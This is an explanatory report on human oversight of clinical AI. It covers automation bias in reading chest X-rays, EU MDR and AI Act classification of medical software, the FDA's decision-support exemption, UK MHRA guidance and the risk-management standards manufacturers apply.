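# Human Oversight of Clinical AI: Medical Device Law, Standards and Certification

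## Human oversight, automation bias and the bodies that regulate clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. Much of it is clinical decision support, which gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop such a system while it is in use. Two EU laws are relevant to this oversight. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, covers medical devices, including software. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems in general. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

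Clinical AI is often used to read chest X-rays. The software draws a box around each area that might be lung cancer. A radiologist looks at the image and the boxes, decides what is there and signs the report. If the software misses a tumour, the radiologist can still see it and report it, and the mistake does not harm the patient. But if the radiologist takes the absence of boxes to mean that the lungs are clear, they will sign a normal report and the cancer will go untreated.

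Ueda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection*, tested a program of this kind sold in Japan. Nine radiologists and nine general physicians each read 312 archived X-rays, 59 of them showing lung cancer, first alone and then with the program's boxes. The program alone found 66% of the cancers. In one case, a radiologist who had correctly marked a cancer withdrew the finding after seeing that the program had marked nothing.

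### Automation bias, over-reliance and unwarranted rejection

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes a definition in which the computer's output becomes a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", and divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a doctor orders a needless scan because the machine drew a box over healthy lung. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour that the machine did not mark.

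Errors of omission are probably harder to guard against than errors of commission, since the screen shows nothing to disagree with. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error when prescribing software gave wrong alerts or failed to give one. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), a small pilot with simulated AI, found that radiologists missed far more cancers when the AI wrongly called the image normal.

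Over-reliance means following AI output that the person should have rejected. Automation bias is one of its causes. The radiologist who withdrew the correct finding over-relied on the program. The radiologist may have deferred to it without looking again, which would be automation bias, or may have re-examined the spot carefully and reached the wrong conclusion. The final answer alone is not enough to tell which happened. This matters for prevention because a warning about automation bias may help a doctor who has stopped checking but does little for one who checks and cannot see the error. Article 14 of the AI Act blurs the two ideas by applying the term automation bias to the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

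The opposite mistake is unwarranted rejection, in which the clinician dismisses correct advice. It was the more common mistake in the Japanese test. When the program put a box on a cancer that the reader had overlooked, radiologists accepted the box in 49 of 101 readings and general physicians in 68 of 116. Overall, the 18 readers found 49% of the cancers without the program and 60% with it. The program found more by itself, at about the same rate of false alarms. A hospital that counted only over-reliance would give a perfect rating to a doctor who ignored every box, even though that doctor would gain nothing from the software.

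For this reason, researchers often set "appropriate reliance" as the goal. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting a system that works well. They rank it as the most demanding of several aims. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder, since the person must notice that an output is wrong while the system appears to be working normally. The X-ray reader must at least detect errors, because the program gives no signal when it misses a tumour.

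### Approving each output, supervising, and reviewing results in aggregate

People often use "human in the loop" for most forms of human involvement without distinguishing between them. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish them by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect without the person's contribution, the person works as a gate, and Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for this arrangement. For example, a radiologist is a gate if the hospital requires their signature before it releases any report, even if signing is routine.

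If the system goes ahead by default and a person can step in, the person works as a switch, or "human on the loop". Their example is an early-warning system in intensive care that monitors patients and sends alerts on its own, while a clinician can override its priorities, adjust its alarm thresholds or escalate a case it has missed. If the clinician is distracted, a system that needs approval stops, whereas one that is only subject to veto carries on. An older and influential scale of automation nonetheless puts "the computer acts if the human approves" directly beside "the computer acts unless the human objects in time".

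Aggregate review happens later and covers many cases together. A senior radiologist might audit a month of AI-assisted reports, or a clinical safety officer might watch for drift, a gradual decline in a model's performance. Such a review can lead to retraining, a new threshold or withdrawal of the software. It can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, but it comes too late for a patient whose tumour the software and the radiologist have both missed. In supervision, the reviewer can act before the output takes effect, so a team that checks a batch of reports before releasing any of them is still supervising.

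Researchers disagree on whether a clinician who approves each output is overseeing the system. Baum and Laux argue that oversight belongs to someone outside the decision chain who has the preparation and power to intervene. They regard a person who clicks "approve" on every case without judgment as a component of the process who provides no oversight. Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Laux, make a similar distinction in one example. In a hospital that uses AI to detect bleeding on head scans, they place the radiologist who uses the tool in the "task layer" and the senior radiologist who audits decisions in the "oversight layer". But they also describe a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report as real-time oversight. The AI Act favours this wider meaning, since Article 14 expressly includes systems that give people recommendations for their own decisions.

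In most clinics, the only person available to catch an error in time is the one already using the software. Baum and Laux accept this and recommend that someone further removed from its use also review the overall pattern of results. They also worry that, after long use, the intensive-care clinician may have absorbed the system's way of assessing risk. That clinician could be attentive and willing to override the system but still miss the dangers it fails to detect.

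### How a device reaches patients in the EU

The EU has no central agency that licenses medical devices. The manufacturer must show that its product meets the law, an independent body checks the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices, and the manufacturer then applies the CE mark.

The process starts from the intended purpose. The European Union's MDR defines this as the use for which a device is intended according to the label, the instructions, the sales material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. The intended purpose can include a check by a clinician. The X-ray program in the Japanese test, for instance, is certified in Japan as a second opinion, so the doctor reads the image first and consults the boxes afterwards. If a European manufacturer wrote the same condition into its intended purpose, the doctor's first reading would be part of the proper use of the device. The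 manufacturer could not then advertise the program for other uses, such as reading images without a doctor.

A device's intended purpose and inherent risk determine its risk class, which is I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest to highest. For every class, the manufacturer must run a risk management system, compile technical documentation and carry out a clinical evaluation, which is a planned and continuing assessment of clinical data on the device's safety and performance. The manufacturer may rely on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A device that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

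Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing whether the device meets those requirements. For Class IIa and above, it involves a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess devices. For most Class I software, the manufacturer carries out the assessment alone. After a successful assessment, the manufacturer draws up a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

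After selling a device, the manufacturer must collect and review experience with it so that it can correct problems quickly. This is called post-market surveillance. National authorities separately carry out market surveillance, checking that products on sale comply with the law. Hospitals that build software for their own use can avoid most of the regulatory process, including the CE mark, if they meet certain conditions. For example, they must justify why no equivalent device on the market would serve their patients adequately.

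The AI Act adds a second set of requirements for medical devices that are AI systems. Such a device counts as high-risk under the Act when the MDR requires a notified body, according to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group of member-state representatives (MDCG, 2025). Industry associations had asked for a single route through the medical device rules, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the 2026 amendment did not grant it. The amendment did postpone the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The MDR may also change. The European Commission proposed a reform in December 2025, and Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* described it as still under debate in September 2026.

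### Manufacturer, deployer and user

The manufacturer is the company that markets the device under its own name or trademark and bears legal responsibility for it. The AI Act uses the word "provider", and the MDCG treats the two as equivalent for AI medical devices.

The two laws use different terms for those who use the software. The MDR defines a user as any health professional or lay person who uses a device. The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The MDCG warns against treating the two terms as equivalent. When a hospital buys the X-ray program, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist it employs is the user. A dermatologist in independent practice can be both. A patient who checks a mole at home with an app is a user under the MDR but not a deployer under the AI Act.

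The mismatch affects who receives a warning. Instructions for use inform the user under the MDR, but they inform the deployer under the AI Act (see the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A manufacturer could therefore fully inform a hospital about when its software tends to fail, but the hospital's management would still have to pass that information on to the radiologists who use it.

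### The US and UK regulators

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices itself. Many AI devices reach the market through its 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval.

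The United Kingdom's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), supervises the market and designates approved bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies, to assess devices for the UKCA mark. Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the CE mark, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. British and American companies that sell AI systems in the EU must comply with the AI Act.

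### The clinician as a safeguard

Regulators commonly treat the clinician's judgment as protection against the software's errors, but seldom state how well that protection has to work. Gaube and colleagues observe that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard, while what it should entail is "typically unspecified". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it can make a system sound safe without any account of what the human does. The paper is a polemic about AI in general and does not count how often makers of medical devices do this. Hospitals can still draw on it to ask any supplier what effect the human check has and what evidence shows it.

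Article 15 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its level of accuracy, but Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", does not say how effective the oversight must be. The MDR's definition of clinical performance refers to the benefit a device brings "when used as intended by the manufacturer". Where the intended use includes a clinician's check, the definition takes that check for granted.

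Leaving the figure out is defensible. Baum and Laux point out that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough", and that the success of oversight depends on the technology, the person and the setting. A figure from a quiet reading room may not hold in a crowded emergency department.

The study by Ueda and colleagues still allows a rough estimate. The program it tested missed 20 of the 59 cancers, so the 18 readers made 360 readings in which they could have found a cancer that the program missed. The counts imply that the doctors, reading alone, found the cancer in 37 of them, or about one in ten. They kept the finding in 36 of the 37 after seeing that the program had marked nothing, so deference to the program explains almost none of the failures. The doctors mostly could not see the cancers that the program missed. They had no patient histories, and doctors in a clinic might do better. But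 a manufacturer that relied on radiologists to catch this program's misses would be relying on a check that caught few of them in this test.

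## Deciding whether clinical software is a regulated device

If software does not count as a medical device, regulators do not examine the manufacturer's assumption that clinicians will catch its mistakes. The EU, the US and the UK all look first at what the manufacturer intends the software to do. In the US, software can fall outside device regulation if it gives clinicians the means to check its advice. In the EU, giving clinicians those means does not remove software from device regulation, although the clinician's role can lower its risk class.

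### Medical purpose under EU law

The MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), a revision of a 2019 document, divides the decision into five steps. First, the manufacturer checks whether the product is software, defined as instructions that turn input data into output data. Second, the manufacturer checks whether the software controls medical hardware or serves as an accessory to a device, since the device rules already cover such software. Third, the software must do more than store, archive or transmit data or perform simple searches. Fourth, it must benefit individual patients, which rules out medical atlases, disease registers and tools that track a laboratory's speed. Fifth, it must have a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease.

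An electronic record that only replaces a paper file is not regulated under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), but a module in that record that flags drug interactions for a patient with kidney disease is. The MDR also covers decision support that combines general medical knowledge with a patient's own data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment. If the software works mainly from laboratory tests on samples such as blood, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) applies instead.

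The MDCG adds that the risk of harm is irrelevant to whether software is a device. None of the five steps depends on whether a clinician will review the output, so a manufacturer cannot take its software outside the MDR by writing in the instructions that the doctor makes the final decision.

### How Rule 11 sets the risk class

Once software qualifies as a device, Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR usually sets its class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Under a May 2025 draft of the MDCG revision, the relevant harm is whatever is reasonably likely to follow if the software's information is wrong.

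Software that only monitors the body's processes is also in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in Class I. If more than one part of the rule fits, the strictest applies.

Many wrong medical decisions can kill, so a literal reading of Rule 11 would put much clinical software in Class III. The MDCG offers a less strict reading in a grid adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The grid classifies software by the patient's condition and by how much weight the software's information carries in the decision. It is illustrative and leaves out Class I.

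| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Non-serious | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIa |

The clinician's role affects which column applies, and therefore the class. Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment is in Class III. Ranking chemotherapy options for a health professional puts software in Class IIa, even though cancer is a critical condition, because the ranking only informs the professional's choice.

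Another of the MDCG's examples concerns therapy software for depression. If the software makes its own diagnosis and adapts the treatment to it, it falls in Class III under a separate rule for closed-loop systems. If a specialist chooses the therapy based on the software's output, it falls two classes lower, in Class IIa, though a notified body would still review the manufacturer's evidence. The classification guidance does not address how often the specialist would depart from what the software suggests.

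Very little software falls into Class I. The MDCG's examples include an app that calculates fertile days for a couple trying to conceive and one that turns selected symbols into speech for people with a communication disorder.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) would rewrite Rule 11, but lawyers disagree about the effect. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, software that confers a clinical benefit and is used for diagnosis, treatment or a similar purpose would generally fall in Class I. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) also expects the new rule to allow Class I, which would free manufacturers from notified body review. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, however, concludes that almost all medical software would stay in Class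 IIa or above.

The disagreement is probably about the exceptions to the new default. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, by the trade association COCIR, complains that the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" in the proposed rule are too open to interpretation. A manufacturer and an authority could put the same product in different classes.

The Commission wants to change the present rule because it thinks the rule is too broad. Its evaluation of the device laws found that the software rules had sometimes led to "unnecessary up-classification", Osborne Clarke reports. A Commission official told a meeting covered by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, that the aim is to match the class more closely to clinical risk. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee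 approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. *Medizinprodukte*, from the German testing companies' association TÜV-Verband, warns that the member states' own position on the reform would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. The association's members have a commercial interest in such checks, but the concern applies directly to software that now needs a notified body and might not in future.

### From device class to the AI Act

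A device's class also determines whether the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, including the duty to design for human oversight, because Article 6(1) applies them when a notified body must assess the device. This covers AI that is itself a medical device and AI that is a safety component of one. The MDCG sets out the results for each class.

| Device containing AI | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
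|---|---|---|
| Class I, with none of the features in the next row | No | No |
| Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| Built and used in-house by a hospital | No | No |

The same test applies to laboratory test software under the IVDR, where only non-sterile devices in the lowest class, A, are exempt. A higher class can make a device high-risk under the AI Act, but high-risk status does not raise its class under the MDR.

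The Digital Omnibus narrowed the safety-component part of the test. According to Taylor Wessing, an AI feature that serves only convenience, user assistance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component merely because it is part of a regulated device, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This change might exclude a scheduling assistant built into a scanner, but it would not exclude diagnostic software, because that software is itself a device.

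If a change to Rule 11 moved a product from Class IIa to Class I, the product would no longer need a notified body's assessment and so would also lose its high-risk status under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The Commission's proposal would separately limit how far the AI Act applies to devices.

The exemption in Article 5(5) of the MDR for software that hospitals build for themselves does not depend on how dangerous the software is. The hospital must not transfer the software to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. It must also meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements and work under a quality management system. But no notified body checks the software, so if one hospital builds a tool and another buys one with the same function, only the bought tool would be designed to the AI Act's oversight requirements. Systems for triaging emergency patients are a possible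 exception, because they are on the list of uses in Annex III, the AI Act's second route into the high-risk category.

### The US exemption for decision support

The US Congress took some decision support out of the FDA's reach in 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's non-binding reading of the law. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

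1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the manufacturer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

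The first condition keeps most imaging AI under regulation. The chest X-ray program in the Japanese test would be a device in the US even if a radiologist could easily check the boxes it draws. The third condition excludes software that advises patients or their carers from the exemption.

The fourth condition makes human oversight part of the legal test for whether software is a regulated device. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result. The manufacturer may use another approach if it allows independent review.

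Two of the FDA's examples show that whether software is a device can depend on what it discloses to the doctor. One program searches a database of clinical studies to rank approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient, and the other does the same for depression treatments. The chemotherapy program is not a device, because it gives the doctor the full study reports and information on which studies best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it provides neither. EU law would regulate the chemotherapy program as a device. The MDCG's own example of software that ranks chemotherapy options falls in Class IIa, so it needs a notified body and, if it uses AI, counts as high-risk.

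### Automation bias in the FDA's 2022 and 2026 guidance

The FDA has used automation bias to explain which clinical software counts as a regulated device, and in January 2026 it changed how it uses the concept. The agency's definition of automation bias, like the one in Article 14 of the AI Act, does not clearly distinguish it from over-reliance.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance of September 2022 relied on automation bias mainly to interpret the third condition. The agency reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer when it is the only one shown than when it appears in a list of options. It therefore considered software that gave a single, specific output, or a risk score for a particular disease, to be directing the clinician rather than supporting a decision, and counted it as a device. Software for urgent decisions also failed the third condition,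 because a clinician in a hurry has too little time to consider other information.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of these restrictions, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute and that held back innovation.

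The 2026 revision moved automation bias to the fourth condition and dropped the passage about single answers. Urgency no longer counts under the third condition but still counts under the fourth, as Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained to manufacturers on the FDA's behalf in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The first version, dated 6 January, still mentioned urgency under the third condition, which National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The FDA reissued the document without that reference on 29 January. The practical result for an urgent alert is the same as before, since software must meet all four conditions.

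The FDA now says that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes such software as capable of being "non-device", but Faruq and Deoras show that it still fails the third condition, so it remains a device in law. The policy can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts the same event within the next 24 hours.

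The National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is a serious gap because if the software wrongly excludes the alternatives, the clinician sees one confident answer, which is what worried the FDA in 2022.

There is little evidence for either version. Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The concern may still be right, but a paper that old is weak evidence of how doctors behave with current software.

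### Scribes and self-declared software in the UK

The UK's MHRA has addressed clinician review most directly in its guidance on ambient voice technology, software (often called a scribe) that listens to a consultation and writes it up. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that some of these products qualify as devices, but not those intended solely to transcribe, summarise the conversation, draft letters or suggest clinical codes "for a clinician to review".

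The word "solely" excludes a scribe that also suggests a diagnosis, because that goes beyond the listed functions. But even a plain summary can do harm if it leaves out an allergy and the doctor signs it unread. To address this risk, the MHRA advises users to consider what information and practices they need for safe deployment, which leaves the hospital to make sure that clinicians read the drafts.

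The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, set up to advise on new rules, found that manufacturers self-declare many AI medical devices as Class I, so regulators and hospitals have a limited understanding of their risks and benefits, according to HTN. The Commission suggests that some of these products may need more scrutiny than self-registration before anyone uses them. It also wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that takes better account of clinical risk.

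### A sepsis alert under the three systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Suppose a company sells AI software that reads the vital signs and test results in a hospital's records and warns a nurse or doctor when a patient may be developing sepsis.

In the EU, the software is a device because it analyses an individual patient's data for a diagnostic purpose. The MDCG gives a close parallel, a score that uses breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level to trigger care for hospital patients who may be deteriorating. The MDCG doesn't assign this example a class. Under its grid, an alert for a critical condition falls in Class IIb if it drives the next steps in care and Class III if it makes the diagnosis. A manufacturer might argue that the alert only informs the doctor and belongs in Class IIa, but if the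 software continuously monitors vital signs, the monitoring part of Rule 11 would still put it in Class IIb. All three classes require a notified body, so the alert is high-risk under the AI Act whichever class applies.

If the hospital built the alert itself and met the conditions of Article 5(5), it would not need a notified body, and Article 6(1) would not make the system high-risk. Annex III might still make it high-risk if emergency staff used it for triage.

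The answer is clearest in the US, because the FDA names this kind of product. Software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm is a device. It gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Adding a detailed explanation would not change its status, since the FDA assumes that the clinician has no time to review it. The new policy on single recommendations does not change its status either, because the alert fails the fourth condition as well as the third.

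The alert does far more than a scribe and has a diagnostic purpose, so the MHRA's exclusion would not cover it in the UK. If the manufacturer relied on a CE mark to sell the alert in Great Britain, a notified body would already have assessed it. If the manufacturer instead used the British route and declared the alert Class I, no outside body would assess it before sale. The British classification rules, which the National Commission wants reformed, would determine whether that declaration was correct.

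### Exemption on the promise of review

Under the US exemption, a manufacturer can avoid device regulation by giving clinicians the means to check the software's recommendations. It does not have to show that clinicians do check them or that their checks catch errors. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". The program's legal status stays the same even if a doctor always prescribes the first drug on the chemotherapy list and never opens a study.

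The FDA justifies the exemption on the grounds that a professional who has enough information about the basis of a recommendation can rely on their own judgment. On this view, the software is closer to a textbook than to a diagnostic instrument. The FDA also has to work within the statute, which refers to what the software is intended to enable and does not require proof of how clinicians behave. As a safeguard, Congress allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring a type of software back under device regulation, after notice and comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

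This reasoning works best when the doctor can see the error in the material they receive. A doctor can notice that a guideline is out of date or that the software lacked a recent blood test. The reasoning works less well for a statistical model. A description of the training data may help the doctor judge whether the model suits their patients in general, but it does not show when the model is wrong about a particular patient. In the Japanese X-ray test, the doctors could see the entire image and still overlooked most of the cancers that the program missed.

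If every product needed proof of effective review, a tool that matches patients to published guidelines could need a clinical study before a hospital could use it, and some useful tools would probably never reach the market. A narrower requirement would fit the existing US conditions better. The FDA could expect usability testing only when a recommendation is based on a model rather than a guideline and a mistake could cause serious harm. Testers would give clinicians some wrong recommendations, with the explanations the manufacturer plans to supply, and count how many the clinicians reject.

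## What the EU Medical Device Regulation requires about users' errors

Once software counts as a medical device in the EU, its manufacturer must meet the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Annex I addresses human oversight and automation bias only indirectly, without mentioning either, through duties to control risk, reduce use error and inform users. A use error is an act or omission by the user that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect.

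### The requirements in Annex I

A device may carry risks if they are acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A company may therefore sell a chest X-ray program that misses some cancers if patients are better off with it overall.

The manufacturer must also run a risk management system for as long as the device is in use. The system must cover known and foreseeable hazards, both during intended use and during "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It would be hard to argue that over-reliance is unforeseeable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of older automated systems, for instance in aviation, overlooked problems that the system did not flag, and that there is also evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

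Section 4 of Annex I tells manufacturers to choose risk controls in this order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through safe design and manufacture.
2. Where appropriate, add protective measures such as alarms for risks that remain.
3. Provide safety information, such as warnings, and where appropriate train users.

Warnings and training rank lowest among the risk controls. The manufacturer must also tell users about any risk that remains after all the controls (residual risk).

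Section 5 deals with use error. The manufacturer must "reduce as far as possible" the risks that come from the device's ergonomics and from the place where people use it. The duty is weaker for users' knowledge, experience, education and training, to which the manufacturer need only "give consideration". Even so, a company that sells the X-ray program to emergency departments has to think about a junior doctor on a night shift as well as a chest radiologist in a quiet room.

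Other sections cover the software's own performance. A diagnostic device must be accurate enough for its intended purpose, and software must perform reliably and repeatably. If the software runs on a phone or tablet, the manufacturer must allow for the size of the screen and the light and noise around the user.

The instructions for use must state the intended users, the device's performance characteristics, its residual risks and any special training or qualifications that users need. Class I and IIa devices need no instructions if people can use them safely without any, but a manufacturer that relies on clinicians to check the device's output could hardly claim this. The instructions need not state how often users catch the device's mistakes. For example, the maker of the Japanese program could report that the program finds 66% of cancers without reporting how many of the missed cancers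 doctors find.

Annex I comes closest to addressing over-reliance in its rules for lay users. Section 22 requires the manufacturer to reduce the risk that a lay person makes an error "in the interpretation of the results". Annex I has no matching sentence for health professionals. But Section 5 applies to every user and does not limit use error to mistakes such as pressing the wrong button, so the omission does not necessarily mean that the legislators left interpretation to professional judgment.

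### Whether these duties reach risks specific to AI

MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) states that the device regulations address software risks but "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". The MDCG says the AI Act therefore has to complement them. Industry replies that the device regulations' general requirements already cover those risks.

The two positions are compatible because the MDCG's statement is only about what is covered "explicitly". A radiologist's tendency to trust a blank screen is a foreseeable hazard, so Annex I already obliges the manufacturer to control it. But Annex I doesn't mention automation bias, so a manufacturer has to identify the hazard itself and could overlook it. Article 14 of the AI Act does mention the bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes.

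The MDCG advises that human oversight can count as a risk control under the MDR, subject to the same order of priority. It also warns that allowing human intervention is not always safe. For example, a surgeon who took over from a highly autonomous surgical system at a critical moment could endanger the patient, so the design should not allow intervention at that point.

### Clinical evaluation of the software or of the clinician using it

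Under Article 61 of the MDR, manufacturers must confirm with clinical data that a device meets the relevant parts of Annex I in normal use and that its balance of benefit and risk is acceptable. Under Annex XIV, they must write a plan that names the intended patients and the expected clinical benefit, gather and appraise existing data, and fill the gaps with new studies. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people. For software in other classes, the manufacturer decides how much evidence is enough and must justify the decision.

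Neither provision expressly settles whether the evidence must cover the clinician and the device together. The case for testing them together rests on the MDR's definition of clinical performance, which ties performance to patient benefit. If a device is intended to give a radiologist a second opinion, patients benefit only if the radiologist acts on that opinion, and data on the software alone do not cover that step.

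Testing the software alone also has support. The MDCG asks for clinical validation showing that the outputs are accurate, reliable and clinically relevant, and a manufacturer could show much of that on archived images without involving a doctor. Such tests are cheap to repeat after every software update, and differences between doctors don't affect the results.

In the Japanese test, the program alone found more cancers than the doctors who used it, so a clinical evaluation based only on the program's detection rate would have overstated the benefit to patients. It would also have missed the improvement over unaided doctors, which is the reason to buy the program. Evaluating the program and clinician together fits the law better whenever the clinician's review is part of the intended purpose. But the manufacturer sets and justifies the level of evidence, so it can still propose a mixture,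 such as its own tests on archived images combined with published studies of doctors using similar products. The notified body that reviews the file decides whether that is enough.

### Two standards that turn the duties into a procedure

Manufacturers usually base their methods on two international standards. The first is ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971. It defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates each risk, compares it with criteria for acceptable risk and adds controls where needed. The manufacturer then checks whether the controls work and whether they create new risks, judges the overall risk that remains and keeps collecting information after sale.

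ISO 14971 requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. Two companies with similar X-ray programs could therefore tolerate different numbers of missed cancers, although both would have to justify their choice under the MDR's test of benefit and risk.

The second standard, IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), known as IEC 62366-1, covers usability engineering, the design of a device around what its users can and cannot do. The manufacturer first describes the intended users and their surroundings. It lists the use errors that the interface might cause and describes the scenarios that could lead to harm. It then designs the interface, including the instructions and the screen, and evaluates it, often by watching representative users work with it.

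A manufacturer that follows this process earns a presumption that the device's usability is acceptable for safety, unless objective evidence shows otherwise. If the manufacturer leaves over-reliance off the list of scenarios, nobody tests for it, and the company may still claim the presumption.

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), its table of example hazards includes overtrust. The final draft recommended that the risk team include usability specialists and people who know the clinical workflow (ISO, 2026).

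The guidance adds no requirements to ISO 14971, and NSF, a testing and certification organisation, finds that it seldom explains how to measure the hazards it names. It also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it would not cover a program that drafts a full radiology report. A radiologist could over-rely on a fluent draft just as easily as on the output of a device the guidance covers.

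### A risk-file entry for a missed nodule

The manufacturer records this work in the risk file. An entry for a chest X-ray program like the Japanese one might begin as follows (a nodule is a small, rounded spot in the lung that may be cancer):

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | A radiologist reads the X-ray and then consults the program's boxes as a second opinion |
| Hazard | The program marks nothing on an image that shows a nodule |
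| Sequence of events | The radiologist overlooks or dismisses the nodule, accepts the negative result and signs a normal report |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with cancer has a normal report, so nobody orders further tests |
| Harm | Treatment starts late and the cancer may have spread; possibly fatal |

The manufacturer must then estimate how likely the harm is, which is difficult. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), an amendment to the usability standard, acknowledges that there is no validated technique for predicting how likely a person is to commit a use error. The amendment allows manufacturers to choose which scenarios to test based on the severity of the harm, without estimating its probability. A missed cancer would then be among the highest priorities for testing.

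A study with real readers can provide a rough figure. In the Japanese test, the program missed 34% of the cancers, and the doctors' final answer was also wrong in 324 of their 360 readings of those images (90%). Both the program and the doctor therefore failed in about 31% of all readings of cancer images (34% × 90%). If 5 in every 1,000 X-rays at a clinic showed cancer (an illustrative figure), about 1.5 patients per 1,000 would receive a falsely normal report.

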